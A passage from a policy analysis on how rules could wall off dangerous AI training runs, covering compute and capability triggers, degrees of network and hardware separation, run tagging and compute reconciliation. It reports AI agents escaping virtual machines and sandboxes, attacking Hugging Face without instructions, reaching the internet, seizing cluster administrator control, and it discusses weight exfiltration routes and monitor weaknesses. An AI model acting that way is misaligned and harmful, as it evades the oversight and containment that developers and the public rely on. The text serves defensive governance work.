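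However, staff use these models on the company's code and documents, which the channel is supposed to keep out of reach, and few staff could do their jobs from an isolated cluster. Logging and monitoring seem practical even at great scale. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its busiest internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. The rule can therefore require tags, logs and audits for everyday internal use without requiring a channel.

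### Mixed purposes and dangerous ancestors

A run often has several purposes. A developer might train an agent to find software flaws both to attack test systems and to repair the company's own code. If the tag recorded only the main purpose, staff could call almost any cyber run defensive. The simplest solution is to classify a run by its most dangerous purpose.

Exemptions for safety work create the same difficulty. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, objects that the company decides which work counts as safety. This is a reasonable objection, because a better method for making a model follow instructions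 also makes it a better product. Casper and colleagues suggest a stricter exemption, which would cover work only if it reduces risk without also improving capabilities and the developer justifies this in writing for an auditor.

Models also inherit abilities. Suppose a developer trains a model on cyber attacks inside the channel, then adjusts a copy to answer customers' questions about their bills. The copy can probably still attack software. Its lineage contains a tagged run, so the copy should carry the tag by default, along with any other model made from the same weights.

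The tag must also be removable. Developers build new models from old ones and use old models to write training data, so within a few generations a permanent tag could cover everything in the company. The rule could let an independent reviewer remove the tag after tests show that a descendant model lacks the dangerous ability. The tests would need to include attempts to bring the ability back with a little further training, because a model may refuse to use an ability it still has.

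### Counting compute

A compute trigger works like a quantity limit for a dangerous chemical. It applies when training uses more than a set number of FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Developers can estimate the total with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes text. N is the number of active parameters, the weights that the model uses for each token. It leaves out inactive weights because some models use only part of their weights for any one token. To process a token, the model multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a sum, which takes about two operations per weight. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more operations per weight.

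Pre-training a model with 200 billion (2×10¹¹) active parameters on 20 trillion (2×10¹³) tokens of text uses about 6 × 2×10¹¹ × 2×10¹³ = 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP.

The developer then adds an RL stage in which the model generates 6×10¹² tokens. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes another 6N, so the total is about 8N per token, or 1.6×10¹² FLOP. The stage uses 6×10¹² × 1.6×10¹² = 9.6×10²⁴ FLOP, which is 40% of the pre-training compute. The true figure could differ a good deal. It would be lower if the developer discarded most attempts before training, and higher if a second large model scored them.

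| Stage | Compute in FLOP | Compared with 10²⁵ (EU) | Compared with 10²⁶ (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2.4×10²⁵ | 2.4 times | 24% |
| RL | 9.6×10²⁴ | 96% | 9.6% |
| Both | 3.36×10²⁵ | 3.4 times | 34% |

The model passes the EU's threshold for systemic risk during pre-training but reaches only about a third of California's threshold for a frontier model. It would therefore trigger a duty in the EU but not in California.

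The RL stage matters more if another company runs it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties for the modification if it uses more than one third of the original training compute. One third of 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP is 8×10²⁴, so this RL stage exceeds the threshold. If the company stopped after 5×10¹² tokens, it would use exactly one third and avoid those duties, although the model might be almost as capable.

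Compute gives early notice, because a developer knows the planned N and D before pre-training begins and can follow the total as the run proceeds. RL is less predictable, since staff may extend a run for as long as the scores keep rising. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technical barrier to defining compute thresholds, while they judge that capability thresholds still need significant work. But the formula measures only the size of a run, not what the model is learning.

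### How developers stay under the threshold, and how to prevent it

The crudest way to evade a compute threshold is to split the work. A developer could divide the pre-training run above into three stages of 8×10²⁴ FLOP, each below the EU's figure, and give each stage a different name. Cumulative counting prevents this by adding up all the compute that went into a model from its first weights onward. The developer could also divide the stages between companies, which Casper and colleagues would counter by treating formal partners as one developer. They would normally exclude the compute behind free, openly available models, but would consider including it if the same developer had released the model within the previous six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and restart the count from zero.

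Experts disagree about whether failed attempts should count toward a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended in 2024 that developers leave out discarded branches, such as four trial versions of a model when they keep the fifth. Casper and colleagues call this a loophole, because the trials helped the developer find the version that worked. For a rule about dangerous runs, the discarded versions also matter because a checkpoint that a developer rejects as a product can still escape a sandbox.

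Distillation is a more legitimate way to reduce the count, and developers have good commercial reasons to use it. They train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose makers reported direct development costs of under $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of its teacher, R1.

Suppose the model in the example generates 2×10¹² tokens of text to train a student model with 2×10¹⁰ parameters. Training the student takes 2.4×10²³ FLOP, or 1% of the teacher's pre-training compute. Generating the text takes another 8×10²³ FLOP. The total is about a tenth of the EU threshold, even though the student may have acquired some of the teacher's most dangerous skills. A lineage record would link the two models, and the rule-maker could then choose whether to count the teacher's compute too. Counting all of it would cover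 every small chatbot that learned from a large model. It would be fairer to test the student because of its lineage, and apply the full duty only if the tests find dangerous skills.

Thresholds also become outdated even when no one tries to evade them. Anthropic's policy uses a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency to illustrate a normal year of progress. At that rate, a developer could match the example's pre-training next year with 8×10²⁴ FLOP, which is below 10²⁵. If two years of algorithmic progress happened in one, the developer would need only about 2.7×10²⁴ FLOP.

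Developers can also make a finished model more capable without adding training compute by letting it reason for longer, make many attempts or work alongside thousands of copies. Adding inference compute to the total would not help much. The example model would have to write 6×10¹³ tokens before inference used as much compute as pre-training, and a group of agents might carry out an attack with a tiny fraction of that. Inference therefore needs a trigger based on what the model is doing.

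Scheduled reviews can deal with gradual gains in training efficiency. Casper and colleagues suggest revising thresholds every three or six months, while Anthropic (2026), in a policy proposal to governments, suggests at least once a year. Developers plan large training runs months ahead, so they need some notice of changes. A regulator could publish ordinary revisions on a fixed timetable and keep a faster procedure for discoveries that suddenly make training more efficient.

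### Capability tests and OpenAI's Critical designation

A capability trigger applies when tests show that a model can do something dangerous. This is closer to the rule's purpose, since a model that can break into hardened systems is dangerous however much its training cost. But the developer needs a model to test, so the earliest result comes from a checkpoint partway through training.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. High covers abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers those that could open new routes. Models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release. Models at the Critical level also need them during development, so Critical is the relevant trigger for work inside the company.

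In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that after several days of new test results the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

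Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better than Sol on this test and, in the process, found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

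Because OpenAI used a "cannot rule out" standard, the duties took effect 25 days before the final designation. Otherwise, Astra would have spent most of August under the weaker controls. A legal trigger should use the same standard, because a developer whose duties begin only once danger is proven has a reason to delay the decisive test.

The case also shows a weakness in relying on capability levels alone. OpenAI had never designated a model Critical before Astra, and Astra took no part in the July attack. The models that attacked Hugging Face were therefore below the level at which OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development. A rule with the same threshold would have left the July evaluation outside the channel.

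### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. The new rate must be twice both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.

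The second condition proved hard to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's wider assessment estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That range includes 2, so the estimate alone is not enough to tell whether the rate has doubled. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, so a compute trigger would have given no warning. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold looked already crossed.

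Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its filings with the US securities regulator show how its position changed. In an earlier amendment to its prospectus, it warned that it might soon meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met in a second amendment, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. According to a document dated the previous day, its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though that assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research, but a legal rule would have to specify which of these triggers the duty.

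Anthropic has admitted in a filing that it did not always recognise accelerations promptly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Outsiders also have little evidence to work with. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors.

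One of the duties attached to this threshold is close to the logging part of the proposed rule. Anthropic plans to collect and keep logs of all critical AI development activities in one place, and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. But the company would need those logs before it met the threshold, in order to notice the acceleration. Anthropic suggests in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter duties, might be sensible, and logging is a good candidate for such a duty.

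### Money and type of activity

Spending and revenue thresholds identify companies that can afford to comply. Anthropic's June proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending threshold can cover a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell. An accountant can check revenue and spending before a training run starts, which is an advantage over capability tests.

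Thresholds based on company size don't measure anything about the training run itself. Anthropic's proposal would not cover a small company that downloads a powerful open model and trains it on cyber attacks, whatever the company produced.

Casper and colleagues would instead count the technical cost of developing a particular model, and let either cost or compute trigger the duty. A developer would find it harder to keep both low than to keep one low. Paying people to write training data, for example, uses no compute but is expensive. Anthropic's version covers only developers that exceed the compute figure and at least one of the financial figures. This spares small companies, but it also lets a developer avoid the duty by staying under the compute figure or under all the financial ones. For a rule about dangerous runs, money is a better basis for deciding how often a company must pay for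 an audit than for deciding whether a run needs a channel.

A trigger based on the type of activity takes effect at the right moment, when a researcher requests a run, because she already knows what the run is for. It also covers small runs, but it relies on her description. The list of covered activities can also fall behind practice. OpenAI extended its monitoring requirement on 7 August to every use of Astra with tools, and by November to all internal deployments with tools. A statute that fixed the list in July would have been out of date within a month, so the list belongs in regulations that an agency can amend.

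### A combined trigger and three runs

Each trigger can do the part of the job that suits it. One workable combination has four steps:

1. A model becomes covered when the cumulative compute in its lineage passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must tag and log every run that trains or uses it, and test it for dangerous abilities at set points. A student of a covered model needs the same tests, and becomes covered if it fails them.
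2. A run on a covered model must go through the channel if it involves RL with tools, tests with safeguards switched off, training on hazardous biological or cyber data, or AI research without human approval of each experiment.
3. If the developer cannot rule out a critical capability, every use of that model with tools must go through the channel, except for internal uses that a reviewer has approved under continuous monitoring.
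4. The developer's revenue and spending determine how often outside auditors visit.

Using 10²⁵ as the starting point is a judgement. California's 10²⁶ would exclude the example model, and a figure below 10²⁵ would bring in more universities and small companies. The combination also misses a specialised biology model trained from scratch with little compute, which would need a separate rule based on its data.

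The first sample run is the pre-training of the example model. Before the run starts, the developer calculates from the formula that it will use 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer tags and logs it from the first day instead of waiting for the count to pass 10²⁵. The run stays on the general cluster because the model uses no tools and the text is ordinary. Tests at intermediate checkpoints might change where later work runs.

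The second is the ten-day cyber run on 512 processors described earlier, starting from the example model after its RL stage. If each processor sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, the 122,880 processor-hours come to about 1.8×10²³ FLOP, less than 2% of the EU threshold. A rule based only on the size of each run would not cover it. The combined trigger covers the model because its lineage has already used 3.36×10²⁵ FLOP, and the run goes to the channel before it starts because it involves offensive cyber training.

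In the third run, 2,000 agents based on the same model spend a month on AI research. Half of their experiments aim to make the next model safer and half to make it more capable. The agents' own weights do not change, so the run adds nothing to their model's training compute, and tests have ruled out critical capabilities. The safety experiments do not exempt the run, because it is classified by its capabilities work. Agents that choose and start experiments on their own must do so inside the channel, but tags and logs are enough if a researcher approves each experiment.

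The result then depends on what counts as approval. A researcher who clicks through 500 experiments in an afternoon has formally approved them but has probably read very few. Chan and colleagues propose measuring how researchers spend their time and how often a later review finds errors that people missed. A regulator could use these measurements to limit how many experiments one person may approve in a day.

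## Separating the work from everything else

Once a run meets the trigger, the developer must carry it out in the channel, and the rule has to specify how separate the channel must be from the rest of the company. The July tests showed that a general word such as "isolated" is too vague. "Air gap" is little better. The term once meant that no cable or radio link joined two networks, but people also use it for networks with a few guarded connections. OpenAI's 2024 paper *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* calls it underspecified and prefers flexible network isolation, which is hardly more definite for an inspector.

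### Five degrees of separation

A rule can require separate records, accounts, networks, machines, or sites and staff, listed here from weakest to strongest. A developer that adopts one of these measures would normally adopt the weaker ones too.

With separate records, the developer files the documents on high-risk runs apart from everything else. The runs themselves still share machines and networks with ordinary work, so separate records do nothing to restrain an agent. They do let an auditor read about the dangerous runs without seeing the rest of the company's research, and they keep curious colleagues from browsing hazardous results. An inspector can also compare the files with the scheduler's records to see whether any runs are missing. Separate records require little more than some storage and administration.

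An account determines which files, machines and tools a person or program may use. At this degree, the ten-day cyber run described earlier would have its own account, which could open only the starting checkpoint and the practice targets. Security specialists call this least privilege. It limits the damage from a stolen password, a dishonest employee or an agent that tries to open files it doesn't need. It also slows work, because a researcher who needs another file has to ask for it. An inspector can request a list of every account with access to the channel, check the names against the approved staff and try to open a forbidden file from an ordinary account. But all the permissions depend on shared software, and an administrator can change everyone else's. In July, agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI cluster.

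Separate networks block traffic between the channel and both the internet and the company's other systems, so an agent that has escaped its account still can't reach another company. But researchers can no longer download software when they need it, and agents can't use the live web. Inspectors can read the network settings, but a better check is to run a harmless program inside the channel that tries to contact a server they control. Any successful connection proves that the separation has failed, but repeated failures don't prove that it works, since the open route may run through a support service that the program never tried.

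Jobs on a cluster often share physical computers, and virtual machines, which are software imitations of whole computers, keep the jobs apart. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents testing OpenAI's defences found ways out of virtual machines. If the channel has its own hardware, an agent that escapes this way ends up among other dangerous runs instead of next to customers' data. Separate hardware also makes reconciliation easier, because an inspector can count the channel's processors directly.

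The main cost of separation is idle equipment. Suppose a developer's high-risk runs need 800 processors on average and 2,000 at the busiest times. On a shared cluster, ordinary jobs use the spare processors. A dedicated cluster needs 2,000 processors to handle the busiest times, and on average 1,200 of them (60%) stand idle. The developer can save money by buying fewer processors and letting runs queue, or by lending idle machines to ordinary work and wiping them before they return to the channel, though each loan weakens the separation a little.

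In the strongest form of separation, the channel has its own building and staff, who do not also work on products. This protects against software and also against people, such as an employee who copies weights onto a drive or a visitor who plugs in a device. An inspector can check door records and staff lists and trace the cables by hand. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean housing research teams inside them, in Iowa or wherever they are. Few researchers would move willingly, and safety specialists who stayed behind would find the riskiest models harder to study.

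### Where the channel still touches the outside

A channel with its own building still needs data, software and a way to check who is logging in. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that OpenAI's training system is not completely cut off, because running and monitoring experiments requires some outside connections. According to Business Standard, the company kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and found weaknesses in almost all of these services in its own tests.

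OpenAI adds context to that finding in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, saying that the testing agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The company has since repaired the weaknesses, although Diario TI notes that outside evaluators have not verified all the repairs. Even if OpenAI's account is right, rule-makers need to give the services that support a channel as much attention as the barriers around it.

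| Crossing | What could go wrong | What an approver should check |
|---|---|---|
| Data and starting models coming in | A document contains hidden instructions for the agent, or customer data enters by mistake | Where the material came from and whether the run needs it |
| Models and results going out | A dangerous checkpoint reaches the general cluster | The tag, the lineage, the test results and the named recipient |
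| Software updates | A package contains a flaw or malicious code | The exact version and its origin |
| Authentication | An agent takes over the login service and acts as a member of staff | Whether the channel can have a login service of its own |
| The log | The connection carries other data out, or an agent alters entries | Whether data can travel only outwards, in a fixed format and at a limited rate |

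Someone outside the research team has to approve each crossing because network equipment can't reliably identify what passes through it. A firewall can block traffic to forbidden addresses, but it can't establish that a file sent to a permitted address is a model trained to attack other computers. An auditor can also compare the list of approvals with the recorded traffic. If the rule treats every unapproved crossing as a breach, an inspector doesn't need to prove that anyone meant harm or that any harm followed.

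Nobody can approve every log line or login, so for connections in constant use, the approver can authorise the connection itself, with fixed limits and an expiry date. The expiry date matters because staff rarely close a working connection, even after the project that needed it has ended. Finished models leave far less often, so the approver can approve each one separately.

Limiting the rate of outgoing data would slow any attempt to copy out a model's weights. The example model from the previous section has 2×10¹¹ active parameters, which fill 400 gigabytes at two bytes each. A log connection capped at one megabyte a second could still send 86 gigabytes of records a day, but copying the weights through it would take 400,000 seconds, or about four and a half days, and monitors would have that long to notice. A compressed copy would take less time. The limit would not stop short messages,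 which were all that September's agent needed, so the fixed format is also necessary to let software reject anything that does not look like a log entry.

### What OpenAI changed between July and November

After the July attack, OpenAI first paused the use of frontier models on its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then examined each type of work separately to decide whether it could resume. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force when nobody is using them.

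Its new network controls follow the principle that a break-in at one point must not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network, and a rule could adopt that principle almost unchanged. If two barriers each fail in one run in 1,000 and the failures are unrelated, both fail in one run in a million. The true risk is higher, because an agent that has passed the first barrier can spend the rest of the run looking for a way through the second, and both barriers may depend on the same software. An inspector should therefore check what the barriers share as well as how many there are.

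The breach of 20 September led to an 11-day pause. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear power industries use to justify a risk. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make them as rigorous for AI. Even so, an approver could examine such a document before a run enters the channel, and an auditor could later compare it with what happened.

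After the breach, OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers of its network and decided not to resume training the model involved, according to Diario TI. It restarted other frontier training on 1 October, without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an "offline world" of stored and indexed web pages where the models now practise. Engadget reports that agents keep their browsers, computer-use tools and code environments but can communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI will keep these restrictions until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", a condition it has not defined. Anthropic began restricting internet access for its newest models two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy.

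OpenAI's tests of its own defences are a useful model for inspections. The company gave teams of agents the code and configuration of its systems and had them work on isolated copies, with goals such as reaching an outside server or crossing an internal boundary. Testers with inside knowledge are likely to find more weaknesses than those who start from nothing, and using isolated copies prevents a successful escape from doing damage. The results now form part of the safety cases OpenAI uses to decide whether training can proceed.

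In November OpenAI set out a wider scheme with four layers of protection: alignment (making the model behave as intended), sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. It applies them during research, internal deployment and release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research it relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring, because it can't yet trust the model's alignment. Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines separate the job from the computer it runs on, and barriers around the network and cloud systems cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

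Once a model enters internal deployment, OpenAI staff can give it access to the internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure. The strict separation therefore lasts only until the review before internal use, making that review the most important crossing. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee it. Both bodies belong to the organisation that wants to use the model, so a legal rule would need a more independent approver.

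OpenAI has also built a central control that can stop a research job from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order. It works through the systems that run the models, so each research team doesn't need to build its own switch. An inspector could time this, but the 35 seconds cover only the last step, after the order is given. In September the automatic stop failed, and staff did not end the run by hand until hours later. A useful drill would measure the time from when an agent crosses the boundary until its output stops.

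### The federal practices of October

On 16 October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and evaluation. The agencies were NIST (acting through CAISSI), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document uses the term "super intelligence" because, as ExecutiveGov explains, a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The guidance is aimed mainly at developers of agents. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as saying that it applies particularly to agents that are not yet on the market and have reduced safeguards, and to other high-risk systems closed to the public. A segregation rule would cover much the same activities.

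The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set, either to define a task or to keep people in charge. A near-miss carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. National Law Review points out that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. July's attack fits the definition, since OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the agents had no instructions to target Hugging Face.

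"Uninstructed" excludes some escapes that a segregation rule should cover. If an outsider hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies regard the action as instructed. That distinction makes sense for investigators who want to know whether the agent itself departed from its task, but it matters much less for a rule about boundaries, because the agent has left the channel in either case.

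| Practice | What developers should do | Connection with segregation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Give agents minimal access, use machines once where possible, and send permitted traffic through a monitored gateway | Separate accounts and networks, and partly machines |
| 2. Readiness | Assess risks and get leaders' approval before starting or resuming; hold drills | An approval step for runs |
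| 3. Monitoring | Define each agent's boundary and watch the model, its software and the network | Makes the boundary checkable |
| 4. Secure monitors | Test the monitors and keep agents away from them and their logs | Separates the log from the agents |
| 5. Evidence | Preserve weights, checkpoints and time-stamped logs | None directly |
| 6. Shutdown | Stop affected agents, pause similar ones and replace exposed passwords | Contains a breach |
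| 7. Recovery | Rebuild systems and confirm that containment works before restarting | Tests the separation |
| 8–10. Reporting | Inform affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public | None |

The first practice comes closest to a segregation duty. It requires a list of permitted network addresses and forbids all others, and it singles out connections through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. The agencies also tell developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which agrees with OpenAI's own test results.

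But the practices only limit individual agents. They don't require dangerous work to have its own machines, building or staff, so a developer could follow all ten on a cluster that also trains harmless products. One risk assessment can cover several runs, which is sensible for repeated tests but lets the developer decide how much runs under the same assessment may differ. A rule-maker could start from the first practice and add a list of activities that must use the channel, a minimum degree of separation for each, and required approval for every crossing.

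Although the practices are voluntary, National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and to influence contracts and the questions insurers ask. A company that ignored them and then had an incident could struggle to explain why in court. This pressure would apply only after an incident, and only if the other side learned of it.

### Delay, realism and the cost of acting alone

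Separation slows research, including safety research. In August OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of its runs with Astra were still waiting to move to the new environment. In September one of the company's security engineers, who writes anonymously on X, explained that people who told him to simply unplug the models misunderstood the work. Training uses many tools and resources, and thousands of OpenAI researchers build, change and test the training environments. Each change may require another connection and another approval.

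However, much of the August delay came from moving existing work into a new system, and a company can avoid some of that delay by building the channel before it needs it. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work first. A rule could require similar priority for safety research whenever the channel is full.

Realism is harder to preserve. Stored web pages go out of date, and an agent that posts a message on a copy of a website gets no reply unless somebody has simulated one. Agents that have practised only on copies may be clumsier on the real web, and researchers may fail to see how they would treat real systems and strangers. According to Engadget, OpenAI maintains that live access is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". It said this only three weeks after restarting, too early to know how the resulting models would perform. Still, the company sells agents that browse the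 web and would suffer if they were poorly trained, so its decision to train them without live access is some evidence that the loss is tolerable. The word "most" implies that some tests need the real internet. These could go through a monitored gateway to a few named sites, with each test approved separately.

People usually reply to both complaints that a rule can reserve the strictest separation for a few activities, as OpenAI did in August with Astra and cyber work. An incident in September showed the limits of that approach. The agent that reached the internet was trying to identify the author of a blog post, a task few people would list as dangerous. By October the ban on live internet access covered all frontier training.

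The reply is stronger if each degree of separation has its own list of the work it covers. Separate records and accounts are cheap enough to require for every run on a covered model. The September breach supports requiring separate networks for all RL with tools, whatever the subject, and the July attack supports requiring them for tests with safeguards off. Separate machines are expensive, so a rule could require them only for offensive cyber training, hazardous biological data and models whose developer cannot rule out a critical capability. The incidents of 2026 give little reason to require separate sites and staff, because the agents escaped through software and nobody carried anything out of a building. A rule-maker worried about theft by employees or foreign governments might still require them.

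Adler also doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that cut itself off alone. His objection applies more to acting alone than to separation, and a rule that bound every large developer would partly address it. OpenAI has come to a similar view. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. In its October policy paper, OpenAI had already asked governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. The company stands to benefit from such a requirement, since it has already paid for much of this work and its rivals may not have. A rule that copied OpenAI's design would favour it, but one that specified what the barriers must withstand would let competitors meet the same standard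 in cheaper ways.

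## Tagging runs and detecting false tags

A channel is useless if dangerous runs never enter it. Nobody can read every job that researchers submit to a large cluster, so software selects jobs for the channel by their tags.

### What a tag contains

The eight fields below are one possible set. They cover what a scheduler, a reviewer and an auditor each need to know. The entries describe the ten-day cyber run on 512 processors, which starts from the example model after its RL stage.

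| Field | Entry for the cyber run | What the entry controls |
|---|---|---|
| Risk class | Cyber, offensive | Which cluster accepts the job |
| Purpose | Train the agent to find and exploit software flaws, with refusals off | Nothing directly; reviewers and auditors read it |
| Base model | Fingerprint of the checkpoint saved after RL | Which weights the job can load, and which older tags also apply |
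| Data class | Practice targets with known flaws; no customer data | Which folders the job can open |
| Compute budget | 122,880 processor-hours, or about 1.8×10²³ FLOP; hard stop at 10% over | When the scheduler ends the job |
| Tools allowed | Command line and debugger inside the sandbox; no internet | Which programs and network addresses the job can reach |
| Responsible person | The researcher's name and staff number | Whom the monitor alerts |
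| Approval | Digital signature of a reviewer outside her team, valid for 30 days | Whether the scheduler accepts the tag at all |

The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the weights, and changing even one weight changes the code. The reviewer's signature covers all the other fields. If anyone rewrites the purpose or raises the budget after approval, the signature no longer matches and the tag becomes invalid.

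The budget is given in both processor-hours and FLOP. The scheduler can count processor-hours exactly, so it uses them to stop the run. The FLOP figure is added to the compute total in the model's lineage, but it is only an estimate because it depends on how heavily the processors were used. Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates if the developer justifies them in an auditable, itemised report. A developer that tagged every run would already have most of the entries for that report.

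### How the scheduler enforces it

The basic rule is that a job without a valid tag gets no machines. The rule must also apply to interactive sessions, where researchers try out code, because a session left open on several hundred processors is effectively a run. A standing tag with a very small compute budget could cover ordinary tinkering.

When the cyber job arrives, the scheduler checks the signature, looks up the base model's fingerprint in a register and compares the risk class with the machines requested. It then counts processor-hours as the job runs. It warns the researcher at 122,880 processor-hours, then saves a checkpoint and ends the job at 135,168, which 512 processors reach after 11 days. The researcher needs a new approval to continue. The scheduler should also add together runs with the same base model and risk class, because otherwise she could avoid the limit by splitting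 the work into twenty half-day jobs.

Each time the run saves a checkpoint, the storage system records the checkpoint's fingerprint in the register with the run's tag. A later job that loads this checkpoint gets the strictest of the risk classes of its purpose, data and base model. Copying the weights to another folder doesn't remove the tag, because the fingerprint stays the same. Altering them slightly changes the fingerprint, and the scheduler refuses to load a model whose fingerprint isn't in the register. A model can therefore enter the register only through the tagged run that made it or through an approved import. Text that the model writes can also carry its tag, so that the lineage of a student model trained on the text includes its teacher.

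### Employees who lie and companies that lie

An employee might use a false tag to avoid a review or a queue, but she gains little if the tag also sets the job's permissions. A cyber run labelled "spreadsheet repair" could not open the practice targets or start a debugger, so she would have to hide the cyber material among ordinary files, where the company's monitors might notice what the agents were doing. Lying is easier when the declared work and the actual work need the same permissions, as defensive and offensive training on ordinary code often do.

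Deception is much harder to catch when the company itself is lying, because it controls the scheduler, the register and the monitors. It can leave a run out of the records or declare it under a harmless tag. Outsiders can check in several ways, but the more revealing checks generally require more access to the developer's machines and secrets.

### Reconciliation

The least intrusive check is to compare the computing work declared for a set of clusters with the total work they did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this compute accounting. If declared uses account for a high enough share of the total, a large undeclared run cannot have taken place on those clusters. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which the developer produces verifiable receipts for every workload, and the receipts must add up to the full capacity of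 its data centres.

Take a developer with 100,000 accelerators, the specialised processors used for AI. Each can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak and averages 40% of that, a share known as utilisation. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so together they deliver

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04×10²⁶ FLOP.

If the declared runs account for 95% of a month's total of about 10²⁶ FLOP, about 5×10²⁴ FLOP remain unexplained. Over two such months, the unexplained compute adds up to about 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to hide a training run at the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

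The calculation assumes that the auditor knows the utilisation, which in practice varies with the model, the software and the time machines spend waiting for each other. On this cluster, each percentage point of utilisation adds 2.6×10²⁴ FLOP a month. If the auditor can establish only that utilisation was between 35% and 45%, the month's total lies between 9.1×10²⁵ and 1.17×10²⁶ FLOP. If the declared runs add up to the lower figure, the cluster may have run at 35%, or it may have used up to 2.6×10²⁵ FLOP more, enough for two hidden runs at the EU threshold.

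Counting hours instead of FLOP avoids this estimate. The cluster has 72 million accelerator-hours in 30 days, and the scheduler can assign each one to a job or record it as idle. An auditor can then find a run on supposedly idle machines, provided that the idle records are accurate. But counting hours doesn't reveal hidden work done during a declared job, because a job reported at 20% utilisation takes up the same number of hours if it really runs at 45%.

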